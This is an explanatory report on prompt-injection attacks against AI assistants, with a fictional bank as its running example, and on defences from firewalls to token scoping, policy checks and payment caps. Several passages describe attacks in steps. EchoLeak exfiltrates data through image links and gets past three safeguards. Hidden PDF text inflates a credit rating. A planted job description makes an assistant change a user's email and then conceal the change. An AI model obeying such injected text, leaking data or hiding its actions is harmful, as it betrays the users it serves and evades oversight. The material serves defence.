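EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at the security company Aim found the flaw and built a working attack.

The attacker sends an employee an email from outside the company. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a work matter, and the retrieval step fetches that email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends out the information in the address.

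*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier that looked for injected instructions did not flag the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise the form of link the attack used. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere on request, and that service passed the information to the attacker's server.

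Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. It still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought up the attacker's email. Ravia made this more likely by writing one long email that covered many workplace subjects.

None of the three safeguards limited what Copilot could read alongside an outsider's email. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. If the example bank's app automatically loaded images linked in the model's answers, the fraudster in the top row of its threat model could collect a stranger's records the same way.

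Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Reddy and Gujral. The public announcement followed on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record, gives Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also includes a 14 June entry from the US cyber agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

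EchoLeak is a confirmed flaw in a widely used product, but it has no known victims. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had an interest in making the flaw sound dramatic, but Microsoft also gave it a high severity score. After the fix, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* (June 2026) recorded another flaw in the same product that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

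#### A credit assessment with hidden text

An injected document can also do harm without stealing anything. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates this on a mock banking app. The app extracts the text of a customer's financial statement from a PDF and asks a model to rate the customer's credit as excellent, fair or poor. The model gave a "poor" rating based on the first statement, but an "excellent" rating based on a second that looked identical on screen.

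Snyk, a security software company, had added white text to the white background of the second PDF. A person could not see it, but the extraction software ignores color and passed it to the model with the visible text. The developers had put their rules in the system prompt, put the customer's document in a separate message, and told the model to answer in one word. The answer still had the required format, so it would have passed a format check.

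The hidden text contained an instruction to award the top rating and false evidence to support it, including a claim that the customer had never missed a payment. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents might still base its rating on the false evidence. Applicants could also lie on paper forms, but a loan officer reviewing the form could at least see the false claim.

This is a demonstration, not an incident at a lender. The published code uses GPT-3.5, an old model, with a setting that makes its answers vary between runs. Snyk does not report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration gives no success rate for a current system. It does show that a document can look harmless to a reviewer while containing quite different text for the model. The false rating is itself the damage, so the attack does not need a conventional flaw such as a missing access check.

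#### Text inside the bank's own records

Instructions can also reach the model from the company's own database. Pedro and colleagues placed instructions in a job description on their test job site. When another user asked to see the available jobs, the assistant fetched the description and followed the instructions. It changed a user's email address to the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over that user's account. It then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

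This attack worked in every run with GPT-3.5, but the researchers could not reproduce it with GPT-4. In a simpler attack, a planted description led the assistant to report that there were no jobs. This worked in all 30 runs when the assistant could make only one query per question, and in 60% of runs when it could make several.

Payment references at the example bank are a similar route, though they leave less room for instructions than a job description does.

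### Attacks that wait in memory

If the example bank's assistant had memory, a false account number saved from a doctored invoice could affect payments long after the customer had forgotten the invoice. Damianakis and Psounis see memory as a new channel for familiar kinds of injection.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe another way to poison a memory that uses an older web flaw called cross-site request forgery. Browsers automatically attach proof of login to requests they send to a site, so a malicious page can make a visitor's browser send a logged-in request the visitor never intended. Suppose the example bank offers its assistant on its website as well as in the app, and lets it remember regular payees. An attack could then run as follows.

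1. A customer who is logged in to the bank visits a page that the fraudster controls.
2. The page causes the customer's browser to send a request to the assistant's memory service.
3. The service sees a valid login, does not check where the request came from, and saves a note with the fraudster's account number as the plumber's.
4. Three weeks later, the customer asks the assistant to pay the plumber.
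5. The application retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input, and the model drafts a payment to the fraudster.

The model isn't involved until the fifth step. The note needs only a false fact, not an instruction, so a filter that searches for commands could let it through. The customer still has to approve the payment, but may look less carefully at an account number that the assistant presents as one they have used before.

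Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built their scenario from reports about AI browsers and did not test it. They give no success rate for such attacks and no example of a victim. Still, each step is plausible, and the first three rely on a web flaw that developers have long known how to prevent.

The delay would also make a real case hard to investigate. On the day of the payment, the logs would contain a genuine customer request and the assistant's use of a saved payee. Nothing in that conversation would point to the malicious page. To find the cause, staff would need a record of when each note entered the memory and which request put it there. They would also have to delete the note, because blocking the page would leave the false account number in place for the next payment.

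## What a web application firewall inspects and what it misses

Banks commonly put a web application firewall (WAF) in front of their websites and apps. The example bank's WAF sits at the gateway, where it can inspect the customer's messages at hop 1, the assistant's answers at hop 7 and the payment approvals at hop 8. Hops 2 to 6 happen behind it.

### How ModSecurity scores a request

ModSecurity is a free program that inspects web traffic using rules that describe attacks. One widely used set of rules is OWASP CRS, originally called the Core Rule Set. Its *CRS Documentation* describes it as a free, open-source collection for ModSecurity and compatible firewalls. Together, the program and the rules process a request in five steps.

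1. Parse. ModSecurity splits the request into its address, headers, cookies and the fields of its body. The words a customer types into the chat become the value of one field.
2. Normalise. Web software can write the same character in several ways, so a slash may arrive as "%2F". ModSecurity converts such variants to a common form, which saves the author of a rule from listing them all.
3. Match. Each rule compares the text with a signature, a fixed pattern that marks a known kind of attack. Most signatures are regular expressions, which can describe many similar strings at once.
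4. Score. Every rule that matches adds points to the request's total. OWASP CRS (2026) gives 5 points for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice.
5. Decide. After reading the whole request, ModSecurity compares the total with a threshold. It blocks the request if the total equals or exceeds the threshold, usually with an error numbered 403.

In the example in OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a request with 2 points passes and one with 7 is blocked. The project recommends a threshold of 5, so a single critical match blocks a request. The name is slightly misleading, because the score counts matches with known attacks and does not measure how unusual a request is. Scores also mean different things in different products. Cloudflare's commercial WAF, for example, offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for its version of the OWASP rules.

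ModSecurity can score responses in the same way, with a separate total. The application has already handled the request by then, so blocking a response at hop 7 could keep a stolen record from reaching an attacker, but it could not reverse a change of address that the assistant had already made.

### Paranoia levels and their cost

The operator also chooses a paranoia level from 1 to 4. Each level adds stricter rules to those of the level below. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for anyone with a website and says that level 1 rules hardly ever cause false positives. It describes level 3 as suitable for online banking, "with lots of false positives", and suggests it for systems that hold financial data. At level 4, removing the false positives could take many weeks.

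Staff remove a false alarm by writing an exclusion, which turns off a rule for the whole site or only for one field or page. They can also run the next, stricter level's rules without counting their points. The logs then show which legitimate requests those rules would have affected, so staff can write exclusions before any customer gets an error.

The project advises against raising the threshold to reduce false alarms, because some attacks match only one rule and can never score more than 5. A threshold of 10 would let all of these attacks through, whatever the paranoia level.

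### Three messages scored by hand

The example below uses three simplified CRS-style rules and a threshold of 5. Real scores depend on the rule version and the bank's settings.

- SQL rule (level 1, critical, 5 points): a quotation mark followed by "OR" and a comparison of two numbers.
- Script rule (level 1, critical, 5 points): an HTML script tag, which tells a browser to run code.
- Punctuation rule (level 3, warning, 3 points): six or more quotation marks, apostrophes, hyphens, equals signs or angle brackets in one field.

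An attacker sends the assistant a textbook SQL injection string, made up of a merchant's name, a quotation mark, "OR 1=1" and two hyphens. If the bank's code pasted this string into a database command, "OR 1=1" would make the command's condition true for every row, and the database could return everyone's transactions.

The second message is the joint-account request described earlier, in which a customer gives the number of someone else's account.

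In the last message, a customer with an online shop asks about a line copied from a payment guide: "Where on my checkout page do I put `<script src="pay.js"></script>`?"

| Message | SQL rule | Script rule | Total at level 1 | Punctuation rule | Total at level 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection string | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Blocked at both levels |
| Request for someone else's transactions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes at both levels |
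| Shopkeeper's question | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Blocked at both levels |

The rules handle the textbook attack correctly, but they block the shopkeeper and let through the request for someone else's records. Moving from level 1 to level 3 only adds points to the shopkeeper's question. A rule against account numbers would stop the joint-account request, but it would also stop every customer who typed their own number. To tell the two apart, the WAF would need the account ownership records held in the bank's internal systems.

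The bank could help the shopkeeper by excluding the chat field from the script rule. That is reasonable if the application always treats a message as plain text, but the WAF would no longer stop script in that field. Pattern rules are generally awkward to apply to free-text chat because a customer can have a good reason to type almost anything, whereas a field such as a postcode has few legitimate forms.

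### How well a WAF stops conventional attacks

In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested ModSecurity 3.0.16 with CRS 3.3.10 at paranoia level 1 and a threshold of 5. They used requests for DVWA and WebGoat, two deliberately vulnerable training sites, and counted a 403 error as a block.

| Type of request | Sent | Blocked | Share |
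|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable attack | 117 | 113 | 96.6% |
| Looks like an attack but cannot exploit the site | 57 | 45 | 78.9% |
| Benign | 75 | 15 | 20.0% |

Catching 113 of 117 attacks is a good result for free software on one of its less strict settings. The 45 blocks in the middle row are a minor problem, since those attacks would have failed anyway. But they show that the rules respond to the form of a request, whether or not it could do any harm.

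The project claims that level 1 hardly ever causes false alarms, which is harder to reconcile with blocking a fifth of benign requests. The sample is small, and Sun and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 12.5% to 30.4%. Requests for training sites may also resemble attacks more often than a bank's ordinary traffic does, and an operator would normally write exclusions for recurring false alarms.

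A high false alarm rate matters more on a live site than in a test, because nearly all live traffic is legitimate. Suppose the example bank receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. At the rates in the study, the WAF would block about 97 attacks and 19,980 legitimate requests, so only about one in 200 blocked requests would be an attack. Customers would notice within minutes. Even if tuning cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the WAF would still block about as many legitimate requests as attacks.

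Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, found a lower detection rate for SQL injection, 87.9%. They ran Burp, a tool that automatically tries attacks on a website, against the deliberately vulnerable site bWAPP. ModSecurity with CRS at level 1 missed 109 of Burp's 901 SQL injection inputs.

The 96.6% and 87.9% figures could both be correct, because the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues counted only exploitable attacks, of several types, while a scanner such as Burp also sends probes that may be harmless themselves. They counted blocked requests, while Branco and colleagues counted detections in the logs. Branco and colleagues report no benign requests in their ModSecurity test, so the test gives no false alarm rate to compare with the misses.

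Both studies used level 1, whereas the project suggests level 3 for a bank. A bank that followed this advice would probably catch more attacks but have more false alarms to remove. Sun and colleagues tested the 3.3 line of the rules, which OWASP CRS planned to stop supporting in the third quarter of 2026. Version 4 moved many rules from level 1 to higher levels, so a bank that upgrades and stays at level 1 should expect fewer false alarms but could miss attacks that it used to catch.

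### Why attacks in ordinary language get through

Neither study included prompt injection, and there appears to be no published test of a rule-based WAF on a set of these attacks. The claim that a WAF misses them is therefore inferred from how the systems work, and a miss rate can't be inferred that way. A bank could measure its own miss rate by sending a set of injections and ordinary customer messages through its WAF with blocking turned off. Version 4 of CRS can log the score of every request, including those that score zero.

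There are several separate reasons to expect a high miss rate, and they arise at different hops.

#### Meaning has no fixed spelling

At hop 1, the WAF checks a message against character patterns. This works for SQL injection because the attacker's text has to form valid SQL once the bank's code pastes it into a command. SQL's small vocabulary and strict grammar limit the attacker's choices, though many variants remain. But a request to a language model for someone else's transactions can be a question, an order or part of a long story, in any language the model has learned.

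Unlike David C, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) calls prompt injection conceptually the same as traditional injection, except that the injected input is a prompt in natural language. That difference is decisive for anyone writing signatures. Singh and colleagues list hostile instructions in natural language as one of three unresolved security challenges for web systems that use language models.

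A bank could still write a rule to block a well-known phrase, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. The rule would catch careless attackers, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that such simple commands no longer worked reliably on the newer models they tested. The rule would also block a customer who wrote, "Ignore my previous instructions and pay the gas bill first."

Some injections do have a fixed form. Kemp's *Defending AI Applications from Invisible Prompt Injection Using LoadMaster WAF* describes attacks that use invisible "tag" characters, which a model may process even though a person cannot see them. Customers have almost no reason to send these characters, so blocking them takes little effort and is unlikely to cause many false alarms. Kemp is promoting its own product, but the mechanism is sound. The rule would not catch the same instruction in visible letters,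 or the white text in Snyk's credit-rating demonstration, which used ordinary characters.

#### Some text arrives by another route

The fraudster's invoice passes through the WAF at hop 1 as an image. ModSecurity can check the file's name and size, but it does not read the words in the image.

Stricter settings could make uploads less reliable without solving this problem. Cloudflare warns that file uploads may trigger its OWASP rules at the strictest threshold. The firewall could therefore block a customer's genuine invoice but let a doctored one through because its file happened to match fewer rules.

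Payment references bypass hop 1. The sender types the reference at another bank, the payment network delivers it, and it reaches the assistant at hop 6 as part of the customer's transaction history. The attacker never sends a web request to the example bank.

Even when hostile text arrives as a web request, it may come long before the attack. A WAF could have inspected TicketOracle's planted review when the attacker posted it, but the request would have contained only a concert review with some extra sentences.

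#### The harmful request can form behind the WAF

When the assistant has a database tool, the SQL first appears at hop 4, past the firewall signatures that could have matched it. In the DeepSeek flaw described by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the attacker's message contained the harmful script in encoded form. The model decoded it, so the plain script first appeared in the model's answer.

A second WAF between the application and the internal services could catch a conventional attack string in a tool call, but it would not stop the joint-account request, because a stranger's account number has the same format as the customer's own. It would work even less well with a database tool. Every legitimate request contains SQL, so rules that look for SQL would block normal use unless the bank turned them off.

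The WAF can also inspect the answer at hop 7, when it goes back to the customer. CRS includes rules for leaked information, which can catch recognisable leaks such as database error messages. If the answer contains somebody else's transactions, the rules have no pattern to match, because those transactions look exactly like the customer's own.

Checking answers also has practical problems. The example configuration in CRS's documentation inspects plain text, HTML, XML and JSON responses. Many chat applications send the answer a few words at a time using a different type, an event stream. A bank that copied the example would have to add this type, and the WAF would then have to hold back the words until it had checked them.

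The project also warns that attackers can use response rules to block access to a site's pages. If someone can get text that resembles leaked data into a page, the WAF may block that page for everybody. At the example bank, a sender could try putting such text in a payment reference. The customer might then get an error whenever the assistant quoted that transaction.

#### An attack can take several messages

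CRS adds up points for each request and its response, then resets the score. Three messages that scored 2 points each would each stay below a threshold of 5, even though they total 6. The application puts the whole conversation into the model's input at hop 3, so the model can combine parts that the WAF inspected separately.

Suppose a customer says they help an elderly neighbor with banking, mentions the neighbor's account number in the next message, and asks for "the same summary for that account" in a third. No single message contains the whole request, and the third can't be understood without the others.

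An operator can configure a WAF to track a user's behavior across requests. The CRS project has discussed moving users to a stricter paranoia level for all later requests once they have triggered a rule. This could help against someone who mixes conventional attack strings with ordinary messages. It would not help in the neighbor example, because every message there scores zero, so the total is also zero.

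#### Each block gives the attacker information

An attacker who receives a 403 error immediately learns that something in the request matched a rule. An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt in response to the last, can then reword the message and try again. Attackers also do this with conventional attacks, but each new attempt has to get past the rules and still form a command that the database will accept. Ordinary language is usually easy to reword without changing its meaning.

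Hiding the error would help only a little. Anyone can download CRS for free, so an attacker can test messages against the standard rules without sending anything to the bank. The attacker would still have to discover the bank's paranoia level, exclusions and private rules through trial and error.

### What learned and updated rules change

WAF vendors update their rules as new attacks appear, and many now sell detectors that learn from examples. When researchers publish a flaw in widely used software, a new rule can protect a bank in the days or weeks before its staff patch the software. According to CRS's documentation, every new detection brings some risk of false alarms, so updates also need testing.

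Updating a phrase list is less effective against prompt injection because attackers can switch to new wording after vendors add the phrases that worked before. Updates also have no effect on payment references that never pass through the gateway.

Learned detectors can recognise some attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. Branco and colleagues trained one on eight types of web attack and then tested it on 131 examples of LDAP injection, an attack on user directories that was not in the training data. It classified about 91% of them as attacks, although it could not identify the type. They attribute the detections to the many special characters that LDAP injection shares with the attacks in the training data. The detector labelled none of 206 benign inputs as attacks, but it left 85 of them undecided for staff to deal with.

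They report that their detector found 96.9% of SQL injections, compared with 87.9% for ModSecurity. The comparison is weaker than it looks because ModSecurity's figure comes from the 901 inputs that Burp sent to one site, while the detector's comes from a different set of attacks. The SQL injection part of the detector was also trained to distinguish SQL injection from three other attacks rather than from normal traffic.

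Their system would be of little use on the joint-account request because of how it prepares text. It first discards words without the special characters typical of attacks. It then replaces unfamiliar words in the remaining text with one general label and every number with another. A stranger's account number would then be indistinguishable from the customer's own. This design is sensible for recognising SQL injection, where the exact numbers rarely matter, but here only the account number makes the request improper.

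Language models can work with the full sentence. Sun and colleagues gave the same web requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max and asked whether each was an exploitable attack. The models caught 111 to 115 of the 117 attacks, about the same as ModSecurity's 113. They wrongly flagged 21 to 30 of the 75 benign requests, compared with ModSecurity's 15. On conventional attacks, replacing the rules with one of these models would have caused more false alarms with little or no gain in detection.

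Eight attacks got past at least one of the four models. Sun and colleagues then asked all four to explain each one. For four of the attacks, every model named the type correctly and explained the purpose well, even though at least one had earlier decided that the request was not exploitable. A model can understand a request and still misjudge it, because the right decision can depend on facts outside the text, such as how the site handles its input or, at the example bank, who owns the account.

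WAF vendors also sell separate filters for prompts. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes one that scores each prompt from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely injections. These filters address the spelling problem more directly than signatures do, but a filter at hop 1 still cannot inspect text that first arrives at hop 6.

### Reasons to keep the WAF

A chat assistant is still a web application. It has a login, accepts uploads and passes text to ordinary code, and an attacker can attack any of these without involving the model. If the bank's developers forgot to use a parameterised query in one search box, a WAF would probably block most attempts to exploit it, judging by the two studies. In an undated article from the early years of chatbots, Cloudflare recommends WAF rules for language-model applications to protect against SQL injection and malicious scripts. Cloudflare sells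 such rules, but the advice is sensible for any application that accepts text from the public.

The WAF also protects systems next to the assistant. The approval at hop 8 is a conventional request to the payments API, and the gateway can block malformed values before they reach it. However, the gateway cannot detect whether the payee is a fraudster. If a doctored invoice has led the customer to approve the wrong payment, the request at hop 8 is still genuine and correctly formed.

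Many commercial WAFs can block bots and limit how often a user or network address sends requests. These limits slow down attackers who guess passwords or try thousands of account numbers, as well as adaptive attackers, who need repeated attempts to find wording that works. An attacker with many accounts or network addresses can get around some of these limits, and they don't stop an attack that works on the first attempt. Limits at the gateway also don't replace limits on model and tool calls inside the loop.

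The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, including some banks. Since 31 March 2025, requirement 6.4.2 has obliged them to run an automated system in front of their public-facing web applications to continually detect and prevent web attacks. The system must be up to date and produce audit logs. A WAF is the usual way to comply.

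Whether this covers the example assistant depends on which data and systems it can reach. Reading bank balances and drafting transfers may not involve card data, but a transaction record could contain a full card number, and the assistant may share systems with the bank's card services. The bank should settle this with its PCI DSS assessor before it removes or weakens the WAF on the chat endpoint.

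The standard allows the system either to block an attack or to raise an alert that staff investigate immediately. Alerts could suit the chat field, where a block may leave a shopkeeper with an unexplained error. But the bank would need enough staff to investigate every alert, day and night, so it would have to remove most of the false alarms first.

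## Limiting what the model can reach

The bank's internal systems hold the account ownership records that a firewall lacks, so they can refuse a request for a stranger's account however the attacker words it. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 for LLM Applications, agrees with David C that designers should expect a model to be fooled sometimes. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, he calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access and do.

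At the example bank, most of these controls belong at hops 4 to 6, between the model and the internal services. They must address three routes described earlier: a plain question that becomes a database query, a request for a stranger's account, and a web tool that opens an internal page.

### Acting as the customer

The application uses one service account for everyone, so the accounts API cannot identify which customer a request is for. A delegated token, which is a signed digital pass that lets the application act for one customer for a short time, would fix this.

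1. The customer logs in, and the bank's identity service gives the app a session token containing the customer's ID.
2. The app sends this token with each message, and the gateway checks the signature.
3. When the model requests last month's transactions, the application sends the session token to the identity service and gets a second token in exchange.
4. The second token names the customer and the assistant acting for them. It permits only reading transactions, works only at the accounts API and expires after five minutes.
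5. The application attaches the second token to its request. The accounts API checks the token and takes the customer's ID from it.

The model never receives either token. Many firms already use the OAuth family of standards for logins, and one of those standards covers the exchange in step 3.

The customer's ID has to come from the login, never from the conversation. Suppose the bank also offered its assistant through a messaging service and identified people by the email address in each incoming request. Anyone who could put a customer's address in a request would get a valid token for that customer and pass every later check.

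Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Someone who copies a five-minute token can read one customer's transactions until it expires, whereas the service account's password opens every account until staff change it. Short lifetimes are harder to arrange for tasks that run while the customer is away. If the assistant could make weekly transfers into savings, the bank would have to store a longer-lived permission for each customer who wanted these transfers, and a thief who copied all the stored permissions could act for all of those customers.

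The bank can limit each stored permission to one kind of transfer and tie it to a cryptographic key that stays on the bank's server, so that a copy of the permission is useless elsewhere. If an outside supplier holds the permissions, the bank also needs a way to cancel them all at once without waiting for the supplier.

### Checking who owns each record

A delegated token identifies the customer to the accounts API, but the joint-account request still succeeds if the API doesn't use that information. For every account requested, the API has to look up who has rights to it and refuse if the customer named in the token isn't among them. Those rights can differ from person to person, so a company's bookkeeper may be allowed to read its account but not make payments from it.

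The API has to check each record separately. The shopping chatbot in Sumit Shah's case would handle several orders in one message, and an API that checked only the first would leak the others. The API should also give the same reply for a stranger's account as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, a customer could use the assistant to find out which account numbers are real.

This also blocks the request for a neighbor's account that the customer spread over three messages. The API receives only an account number and a customer ID, not the conversation, and it rejects the request because the two don't match.

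A database can apply a similar rule, called row-level security, by adding a condition to every query so that it returns only the current customer's rows. Pedro and colleagues put such a condition in the prompt, and the model dropped it when the user claimed to be someone else. The model can't drop a condition that the database adds after receiving the query. However, developers have to make sure that the SQL the model writes cannot change which customer counts as current, and that the application's login lacks permission to turn the rule off.

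### Offering narrow tools

The bank can also keep the model from freely choosing queries, addresses or account numbers. Each tool below accepts only typed parameters, values of a stated kind such as a date or an item from a fixed list. Ordinary code rejects anything else.

| Broad tool | Narrow replacement | What the model supplies | What the application supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run any database query | Add up spending | A category from a list and two dates | The customer's ID and a parameterised query |
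| Open any web address | Look up a company | A company registration number | The web address of the company register |
| Read any account | Read one of the customer's accounts | A choice from that customer's accounts | The account number |

With the first of these tools, the assistant can still answer "How much did I spend on trains last winter?" but not a question that no developer anticipated, such as whether the customer spends more on taxis after payday. The bank can record questions its tools can't answer and build tools for the common ones. It could instead let the model keep writing its own SQL. Each query would run with a time limit on a read-only copy of just that customer's rows, so the worst result would be a wrong answer about the customer's own money.

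Types constrain the form of a value but don't ensure that it is the right one. The account number on the fraudster's doctored invoice, for example, is a valid account number. A payment tool that accepted only saved payees would stop that attack, but the customer could no longer use the assistant to pay a new plumber. If the bank wants to keep that feature, it has to rely partly on the customer's approval.

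### Restricting outbound connections

With the company-lookup tool, the model can't reach internal pages because it no longer writes an address. If the bank still needs a general web tool, it can run the tool on a separate server whose network rules allow connections only to listed outside sites. The rules should apply to the IP address as well as the site's name, since a name registered by an outsider can point to a machine inside the bank. They also have to apply again whenever a site redirects the tool to another address.

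The planted review that bypassed the approved list in TicketOracle's prompt would not have affected network rules. If those rules had failed, requiring a login on the administration service would still have protected the user records.

Data can also leave through the customer's browser, as it did in EchoLeak. The simplest defence for the example bank is to show answers as plain text and load nothing automatically, which is enough for balances and fees. If the bank later wants to show images, its list of approved sites should leave out any service that fetches other pages on request, because EchoLeak sent data out through one.

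### Masking personal data

Masking replaces personal details with labels before the text reaches the model. The application could send the model "account A" and "payee 3", keep a private list of what the labels stand for, and restore the real details at hop 7. The vendor that hosts the model then never receives the account numbers, and a leaked copy of the model's input reveals less.

Labels can also limit what the model can request. If the account tool accepts only labels, a customer cannot use it to reach a stranger's account by typing the account number, because the application has created no label for that account.

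Masking works best on fields with a known format. In free text, such as a payment reference that reads "rent from Priya, flat 4", software that searches for names and addresses will miss some of them. Amounts, dates and merchants usually have to stay unmasked so that the model can answer questions about spending, and a few of these details may be enough to identify someone. The bank should therefore treat masked text as customer data.

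### Keeping credentials out of the prompt

Natanzi and Tang's advice to keep secrets out of the system prompt also applies to everything else the model reads. A developer might paste a sample request with a working key into a tool description. A database error message can include the password the application used to connect.

The application should attach credentials only after the model has written its tool call, and remove any that appear in the result before the next pass through hop 3. If a password does reach the prompt, staff should replace it, because deleting it from the prompt would leave copies in the chat logs and possibly with the vendor.

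### How the controls change the three routes

| Control | Question that becomes a database query | Request for a stranger's account | Fetch of an internal page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | Identifies the customer to the database's row rules | Identifies the customer to the accounts API | No effect if the page requires no login |
| Ownership check | Returns only the customer's rows | Refuses the request | No effect unless the internal service also checks |
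| Narrow tools | Remove free SQL | Offer only the customer's own accounts | Remove free addresses |
| Outbound limits | No effect on the query | No effect on the request | Block the connection |
| Masking | Hides some details if rows leak | Hides some details if records leak | Helps only if the application also masks web pages |
| No credentials in the prompt | Keeps the database password from the attacker | Keeps the API password from the attacker | Keeps passwords on the page from the model, if the application removes them |

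The first two controls work only in combination. The token identifies the customer but doesn't block any requests. The ownership check can't tell whether the customer is the owner if it receives only the service account's name.

No control in the table stops the model from drafting a payment to the fraudster on the doctored invoice, because the customer owns the account and has asked for a payment.

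### A policy check between the model and its tools

Some rules depend on information that no single internal service has. The accounts API can check ownership, for example, but it has no record that the same conversation has already produced 40 tool calls. The bank can apply these rules by putting a policy check between hops 4 and 5. The check is ordinary code that examines each tool call and decides whether the application may run it.

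Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) write in *AEGIS* that most current agent software passes the model's tool calls straight to execution, with no general control point in between. They add that monitoring after the event can record a harmful action but not prevent it.

For the plumber's invoice, the check might ask the following about the call that proposes a payment.

1. Is this tool on the list for retail customers?
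2. Do all the parameters have the right type?
3. Does the account to be debited belong to the customer named in the token?
4. Is the amount within the customer's limit?
5. Has the conversation stayed within its budget of 20 tool calls?

The application runs the call only if every answer is yes. The third question repeats the API's ownership check. The bank should still keep the check in the API, because an attacker may reach the API without going through the assistant. That happened with the recruitment chatbot used by McDonald's franchisees.

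Developers also have to decide what happens when the check itself breaks. In a tutorial in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the developer deliberately points the policy at a missing field, and the software denies the call instead of allowing it. Engineers call this failing closed. It means a fault in the policy service can stop the whole assistant, which is usually acceptable for a bank because customers can still use the ordinary app.

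There is some evidence that such checks work. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a set of defences for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. One of them limits each session to a table of permitted tool calls and signs the calls so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, which adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. On a benchmark of 847 scenarios, the defences together cut the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the table. An attack can also succeed using only permitted calls, as the doctored invoice would.

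### What the Agent Control Standard specifies

A bank that uses agents from several suppliers may have to rebuild this check for each one. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard intended to let a firm write a policy once and enforce it on different agent frameworks. The first version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced on 2 September that the standard's creators had donated it to OWASP's generative AI project.

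The main mechanism in the Agent Control Standard is the hook, a point where the agent's software pauses for a verdict from a separate component, the "Guardian Agent". According to the standard's launch statement, hooks fire when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds others, including hooks for document retrieval and the final response. In the launch statement, a verdict can allow, deny or modify the action. Fogel also lists asking about the action and deferring it. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which helped found the standard and sells agent security products.

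The standard's two further parts are Trace and Inspect. Trace defines a common format for recording what an agent did, so that a security team can use the records in its existing monitoring systems. Inspect defines a list of the agent's current components, such as its models, tools and memory stores, which must be updated whenever they change. A firm can implement a small mandatory core first and add other features later.

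The standard specifies where a check should happen and how to report the verdict, but each vendor decides how its Guardian Agent reaches that verdict. A vendor could use a language model instead of ordinary code, and an attacker might then be able to fool the guardian with the same invoice that fooled the assistant. A bank should ask the vendor which verdicts come from fixed rules.

It is also early to depend on the standard. At launch, its contributors were still working out how an agent should prove its identity and obtain short-lived credentials. In the Agent Control Standard project's roadmap from before the donation, version 0.1 was a public preview, and extending the Model Context Protocol to support denying and modifying calls was deferred to version 3. The example bank wrote its own assistant application, so it can add a policy check without waiting for any of this.

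Buyers should also read the name carefully. Microsoft's specification has the same initials and also checks tool calls, but it is a separate project.

### Capping losses across all sessions

Suppose the example bank limits each customer to £500 a day in payments drafted by the assistant. That protects one customer reasonably well. But if a fraudster sends doctored invoices to many customers and 2,000 of them each approve a £500 payment on the same day, they lose £1,000,000 in total without anyone exceeding the cap.

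Fernandez (2026) argues in *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft specification, that any check that considers each request in isolation cannot detect harm that builds up from individually valid requests, so the check has to keep a record of earlier requests. At the bank, that record has to cover all customers together.

The bank could add a cap of £100,000 a day on the total of all assistant-drafted payments to new payees. The attack would then stop after at most 200 payments of £500, cutting the maximum loss by 90%. If customers normally send £60,000 a day this way, the cap leaves room for a busy day. However, an attacker could use up the £100,000 and shut off the feature for honest customers. Once the total reaches the cap, the assistant should therefore send customers to the bank's ordinary payment screen, which has its own fraud checks, instead of refusing to help.

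A smaller cap on each new payee would stop a careless fraudster sooner. If no new payee could receive more than £5,000 a day through the assistant, a single account would reach the limit after ten victims. A fraudster with 200 accounts could get around this, so the bank still needs the overall cap.

A limit that resets at midnight lets each customer send £500 just before and £500 just after, which doubles the possible loss to £2,000,000 within minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The code also has to check the total and add the new payment in a single step. If it checks first and adds later, it could compare a thousand payments approved at the same moment against the same unused allowance and let them all through.

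These money caps belong in the payments API, which receives the approval at hop 8. A policy check between the model and its tools would count drafts toward them, including drafts that customers reject.

### Customers' own agents

Even if a bank restricts its own assistant, a customer can give someone else's agent a username and password, and that agent can log in through the ordinary website. In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) reported that major US banks were detecting agents they had not approved inside customer accounts. The customer had usually given permission, but most banks require customers to log in themselves.

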